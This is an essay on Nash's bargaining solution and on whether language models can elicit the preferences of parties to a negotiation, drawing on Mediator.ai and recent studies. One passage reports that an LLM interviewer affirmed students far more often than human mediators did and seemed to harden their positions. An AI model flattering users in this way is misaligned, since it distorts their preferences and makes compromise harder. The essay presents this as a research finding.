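In Nash's theory, the signed deal becomes the new disagreement point. Suppose Bill and Jack have agreed to swap the book for the pen, for gains of 8 and 3. Nash's original deal, worth 12 and 5, would add gains of 4 and 2, with a product of 8. Letting Bill keep the ball would add 6 and 1, with a product of only 6. Nash's original deal is therefore still the solution, and neither man can lie about his fallback because both have signed it.

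The second stage doesn't correct an unfair first deal. If Bill had pressured Jack into accepting very little, Jack would start the new talks from that position. People who expect a second stage also have a reason to bargain harder in the first. When both value money linearly and can divide the new gains freely, Bill keeps every dollar he won from Jack in the first deal.

### Why few negotiators adopted these tools

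Spector (1993) argues in *Supporting Negotiations* that the main obstacle to such methods in diplomacy is that diplomats see negotiation as an art. Most have no training in quantitative methods and know little about research on negotiation, while the specialists tend to promote a technique without first asking what negotiators need. Delegations often arrive at complicated talks having barely analysed their own interests, let alone anyone else's, and many countries can't afford to do more. Spector worked with practitioners but gives no survey to support this judgment. Private disputes had not changed much by 2010, when Chalamish and Kraus noted that nearly all online dispute services still relied on human mediators.

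Spector thinks these tools are most useful before talks begin, mainly to a negotiator's staff. In 1978 an American team preparing to negotiate over military bases in the Philippines scored the issues for both countries, much as analysts had done for the Panama Canal, and looked for packages that might suit both. The team did not need the Philippine side to cooperate or reveal anything.

Negotiators have been more willing to use models that predict the physical effects of a deal. Spector gives the example of RAINS, a model that a United Nations commission used to test proposals for cutting the emissions that cause acid rain in Europe. Countries can check such a model against air measurements, and none has to say how much it would pay for cleaner forests.

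## Can language models supply the missing utilities?

Negotiation software has mostly asked people to score or rank the issues themselves. A language model could instead interview each party in ordinary words and then judge which of two draft agreements that party would prefer. With enough of these judgments, a computer could score every draft and look for the one with the highest Nash product.

The website Mediator.ai began offering this in April 2026. Its founder, posting as "sanity", announced it in a *Show HN* thread on the forum Hacker News. Eight years earlier, the founder had hired a mediator to help with a prenuptial agreement and found the meetings useful but unsystematic. Nash's solution seemed to offer a system, but nobody appeared to use it. The founder blamed the need for utility functions, which "even experts have trouble producing" for complicated negotiations.

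Mediator.ai interviews the parties and then uses a genetic algorithm to search for an agreement. The algorithm scores a set of drafts, keeps the better ones, and combines or alters them to make new drafts. The founder claims that language models are poor at giving a draft a numerical score but good at comparing two drafts.

If that is right, the method saves the parties a lot of work, because the model can answer thousands of comparisons and nobody has to fill in a score sheet. The parties also don't have to treat the issues separately. A mother can say that she wants the house only if the children live with her on school nights, which separate scores can't express. The search can also cover terms that neither party had thought of.

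### From comparisons to scores

One standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option a positive number, called its strength, and assumes that the chance of choosing option i over option j is

sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

Suppose Ann and Bob have two draft agreements, and a language model has interviewed them. The model compares the drafts with each other and with having no deal many times, and its answers vary a little.

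| How often the model picks | For Ann | For Bob |
|---|---|---|
| draft 1 over draft 2 | 80% | 33% |
| draft 1 over no deal | 97% | 67% |
| draft 2 over no deal | 89% | 80% |

Ann's column fits strengths of 32 for draft 1, 8 for draft 2 and 1 for no deal. For example, 32 / (32 + 8) is 80 per cent. Bob's column fits strengths of 2, 4 and 1. Real answers would not fit so neatly, so a computer would find the strengths that make the observed answers most likely.

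Only the ratios between strengths matter, so analysts often use logarithms, which turn ratios into differences. In base-2 logarithms, Ann's scores are 5, 3 and 0, and Bob's are 1, 2 and 0.

### What the scores leave out

We can now calculate the Nash product, measuring each person's gain from the score for no deal.

| Draft and scale | Ann's gain | Bob's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| draft 1, strengths | 31 | 1 | 31 |
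| draft 2, strengths | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| draft 1, logarithms | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| draft 2, logarithms | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The strengths select draft 1 and the logarithms select draft 2, although both scales predict the same choices. More comparisons between sure outcomes would not show which scale matches Ann's utility. We could find out by asking her to compare draft 2 with a lottery, as in the standard gamble. If the logarithmic scale is right, she should like draft 2 as much as a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of draft 1 and a 40 per cent chance of no deal. If the strength scale is right, the chance of draft 1 in that lottery would be 23 per cent.

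Analysts usually choose the logarithms because they assume people make more mistakes when two options are closer in value. But mistakes also depend on how easy the options are to compare. Ann would always choose draft 1 with an extra dollar over draft 1 without it. The model would predict this choice correctly every time, so the gap in value would look large even if Ann hardly cares about a dollar.

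The problem is worst when people divide money. A competent model will always pick $51 over $50 for Jack, whether he is cautious or bold, so its answers give only a ranking. Shapley showed that rankings alone can't support a compromise between two people. In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025) also warn that fitting numbers to comparisons can distort utilities in ways that keep a person's ranking the same but change Nash's solution.

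A model could instead compare lotteries on Jack's behalf. It would need to learn from the interview how he feels about risk, and people are inconsistent even when they compare lotteries for themselves.

Another option is to estimate what each person would accept instead of measuring utility. The founder's stated aim is an agreement that all parties are likely to accept. In our example, the chance that both accept is 0.97 × 0.67, or 65 per cent, for draft 1 and 0.89 × 0.80, or 71 per cent, for draft 2. Bastianello and LiCalzi interpret the product this way, and their interpretation doesn't need lotteries. But the 89 per cent only measures how a model's answers vary. Someone would have to check that people like Ann accept such drafts 89 per cent of the time.

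### Can a model answer for someone else?

No independent test of Mediator.ai appears to have been published, but researchers have tested parts of the idea. Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did so for university course selection in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*. Some business schools ask students to enter a value for each course and for pairs of courses that go well or badly together, and students often make mistakes. The researchers had a language model read one description of a student's wishes and then compare possible five-course schedules. They used its answers to correct an estimate based on the student's own entries.

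Every model tested got more than 71 per cent of the comparisons right. The corrected estimates led to schedules worth 19.3 per cent more to the students than the schedules their original entries would have produced. When students answered 20 comparisons themselves, the improvement was 14.2 per cent.

However, these students were simulated. Another language model wrote their descriptions from a full list of their values, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when real people forget to mention something or don't know what they want. Judging by the rank correlations that Soumalias and colleagues report, even the corrected estimates put only about 69 per cent of pairs of schedules in the right order, up from 63 per cent. The task was also easier than Nash's, because finding the best available schedule for a student requires only her ranking of the schedules.

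In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) asked 38 students to prepare for a dispute with two fictional roommates about chores, guests and quiet hours. A language model interviewed 20 of them for 8 to 10 minutes, and professional mediators interviewed the others. A separate part of the automated system predicted each student's preferences with a typical error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the human mediators.

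The interviews also seem to have changed what the students wanted. The model affirmed what they said in 36.6 per cent of its messages, about twice as often as the human mediators did. Afterwards, students who had talked to the model rated the issues 0.20 points more important on average on a five-point scale, while those who had talked to a person rated them 0.36 points less important. An interviewer that makes people less willing to compromise would make mediation harder. Bergen and Kraus then told the model to challenge vague answers and affirm less, which reduced the rate to 16.8 per cent with 22 new students. None of the students went on to negotiate, so we don't know whether either version would have led to better agreements.

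Preferences can also change during the talks. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had people play a seller arguing with a customer about a basketball jersey. Before the argument, the sellers divided 100 points among a refund, the two sides' reviews of each other and apologies. Afterwards, they stated their preferences again. The average rank correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.58, where 1 would mean the order had not changed. Some of the difference may come from carelessness rather than a change of mind, but either would be a problem for a settlement calculated from the first set.

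### Improving a deal people already have

In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) ran the closest test of whether a model can predict which settlement people will choose. They recruited 344 people to negotiate the sale of a web domain from a teacher, who had bought it by mistake, to a small business owner. For some pairs, a language model then interviewed each person privately and wrote a new agreement, which replaced the old one only if both accepted it.

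Both people accepted in 87 per cent of these pairs, which means each person accepted about 93 per cent of the time if their decisions were independent. People in these pairs were also more satisfied with their final agreements than people in the other pairs, by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale. By contrast, Yang and Nyarko report that only 3 of 14 pairs who had reached an inefficient deal improved it with Negotiation Assistant, and 21 of 163 with Inspire. Those programs relied on scores people had given before the talks, and required them to reopen the negotiation to get a better deal.

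The model did well at finding new terms. Its proposals rarely changed the price but added other terms, which people had almost never put in their own agreements. This is easier than finding Nash's solution, because you can add a term that helps both sides without measuring how much it helps. If a dozen additions would have pleased both people, we can't tell from the experiment whether the model chose the fairest. The participants could also copy their wishes from written instructions, and they knew they were not competing with each other for a bonus.

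Accurate information about both sides' preferences doesn't guarantee a sensible price either. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) describes negotiations between language models, some of which had information about what the other side wanted. Their estimates of those preferences were fairly accurate, but the final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much each side cared about price. This is a reason to calculate a settlement from explicit scores instead of just asking a model for a fair one.

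### Asking only which way to move

Gupta and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need utilities at all. The mediator finds out each party's favourite agreement and asks in which direction each would most like to change the current draft. She then calculates

new draft = old draft + α(r₁u₁ + r₂u₂).

Here u₁ and u₂ are arrows of length 1 pointing in the two preferred directions, r₁ and r₂ are the distances from the draft to each party's favourite, and α sets the size of the step. The party whose favourite is further from the draft therefore has more influence. The draft stops moving when the arrows point in opposite directions and the distances are equal, because the two pulls then cancel out.

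Suppose Ann wants a shared kitchen cleaned seven times a week and Bob wants it cleaned once. If the draft says five times, Ann is two away from her favourite and Bob is four away from his, so the draft moves towards Bob's and settles at four, where both are three away. Joint Gains, the Finnish program, would have stopped at five, because no change from there helps both of them.

Nash's solution is also four if each person's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from their favourite, and failing to agree is as bad for each as getting the other's favourite. If Bob's dissatisfaction grows with the fourth power instead, Nash's solution moves to about 4.6. But Bob still wants less cleaning whenever the draft is above one, so the direction method stays at four. Gupta and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that no method based only on directions can always find Nash's solution,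 or always find Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

Their method does keep versions of Nash's four conditions.

| Nash's condition | In the direction method |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | holds if each party's dissatisfaction curves upwards smoothly |
| Symmetry | holds |
| Scale invariance | holds in a stronger form: any new numbers that keep a party's ranking give the same result |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | holds if the draft can come to rest at only one point |

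This doesn't contradict Nash's theorem or Shapley's argument, because the method uses distances between agreements as well as preferences. But those distances depend on how the mediator describes the agreements. If Ann and Bob discuss the number of days between cleanings, Ann's favourite is one and Bob's is seven. The method then gives a cleaning every four days, less than half as often as before.

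It also ignores the disagreement point. If Bob would rather move out than have the kitchen cleaned more than three times a week, the method still produces a schedule of four. Rawls might have welcomed this, since it removes the advantage of having a good alternative, but Bob can still move out instead of accepting the schedule.

Gupta and colleagues tested the method only in simulations. In one, groups of ten investors chose a shared portfolio, and the mediator inferred their preferred directions by asking which of two portfolios they liked more. Accuracy improved with the number of questions, which ranged from 1 to 10,000 per investor at each step. Real people wouldn't answer thousands of questions, so a language model might have to answer for them, which would introduce errors.

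### Lying to the interviewer

One user in the Hacker News thread expected people to beat Mediator.ai by pretending to care more than they do. Another replied that Nash's solution prevents this, because calling everything a million times more important doesn't change the outcome. But Ann's earlier lie worked by exaggerating one item relative to another, and she could tell the same lie in an interview as easily as on a score sheet.

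The founder conceded that people could overstate what they would have without a deal, but argued that doing so risked losing a good agreement, and so called the method incentive compatible in direction, though not formally. The risk is real, but a party can still gain by overstating its fallback if the mediator believes the claim and an agreement looks possible.

Negotiators can still lie about their preferences when a language model interprets what they say. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) uses a language model to turn remarks about which issues matter into probabilities about what an opponent wants, and assumes that the remarks are broadly truthful. It suggests that later versions could give less weight to remarks that don't match a party's offers, but a careful liar would make offers that match.

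Yang and Nyarko reduce the temptation by holding the interviews after the deal. A buyer who urgently needs the domain will hide this while they are negotiating the price, because the seller could ask for more. Once they have agreed on a price, she can safely admit it, and the model may find that the seller wants a quick sale too. But she could still exaggerate to get better terms in the new agreement.

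The parties must also trust whoever runs the model, since both sides tell it their secrets. Yang and Nyarko discuss an objection by the legal scholars Khan and Pozen that a company can't be loyal to its users when it also has a duty to its shareholders. Yang and Nyarko think this matters less when the mediator serves two people in one transaction and doesn't make money from their information. It would matter more if, say, an insurer supplied the mediator for disputes with its own customers.

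### Who has the better alternative?

Mediator.ai illustrated its service with a fictional dispute over a bakery. Maya and Daniel had agreed to own it equally, but Daniel took another job, and Maya now wanted 70 per cent. The proposed agreement gave her 60 per cent and gave Daniel a way to get back to half. Several users thought this was unfair to him, partly because his other job had paid the rent on the flat they shared.

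The result depends on what happens if the talks fail, so better scores would not settle this argument. If the original contract would still apply, Daniel can keep his half and needs something in return for giving up any of it. If the bakery would close, he might accept 60–40 to save it. An interviewer can ask both of them what they expect, but someone still has to decide which answer to use.

Another user complained that Mediator.ai did not account for power, since a person who hardly cares about an issue can still veto a deal that matters greatly to the other person. Nash's solution does account for the veto, through the disagreement point, but Rawls objected to this kind of bargaining advantage.

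In *Game Over* (2024), the law professor Eidenmüller argues that AI will increase this kind of advantage, because large companies can afford better tools and have more data to train them on. They could work out the least the other side would accept and offer only slightly more. He therefore doubts that the two sides will quickly split the gains equally, as they could if software made both sides' preferences and alternatives visible.

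His example is Walmart, which in 2022 began using a chatbot to renegotiate terms with 89 of its suppliers. The chatbot asked for discounts or more time to pay, and in return offered 30, 60 or 90 days' notice before Walmart could end a contract. It reached agreement with 64 per cent of them, and Walmart reported average savings of 1.5 per cent. Suppliers could choose only from the options Walmart had written. The example doesn't show that Walmart got a larger share than its human buyers would have.

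A mediator shared by both sides, like Yang and Nyarko's, would answer Eidenmüller's point about unequal tools, but not his other argument that large companies can use software to find better alternatives for themselves or to make the other side's worse. If an honest mediator used those alternatives as the disagreement point, Nash's solution would still give the company a larger share.
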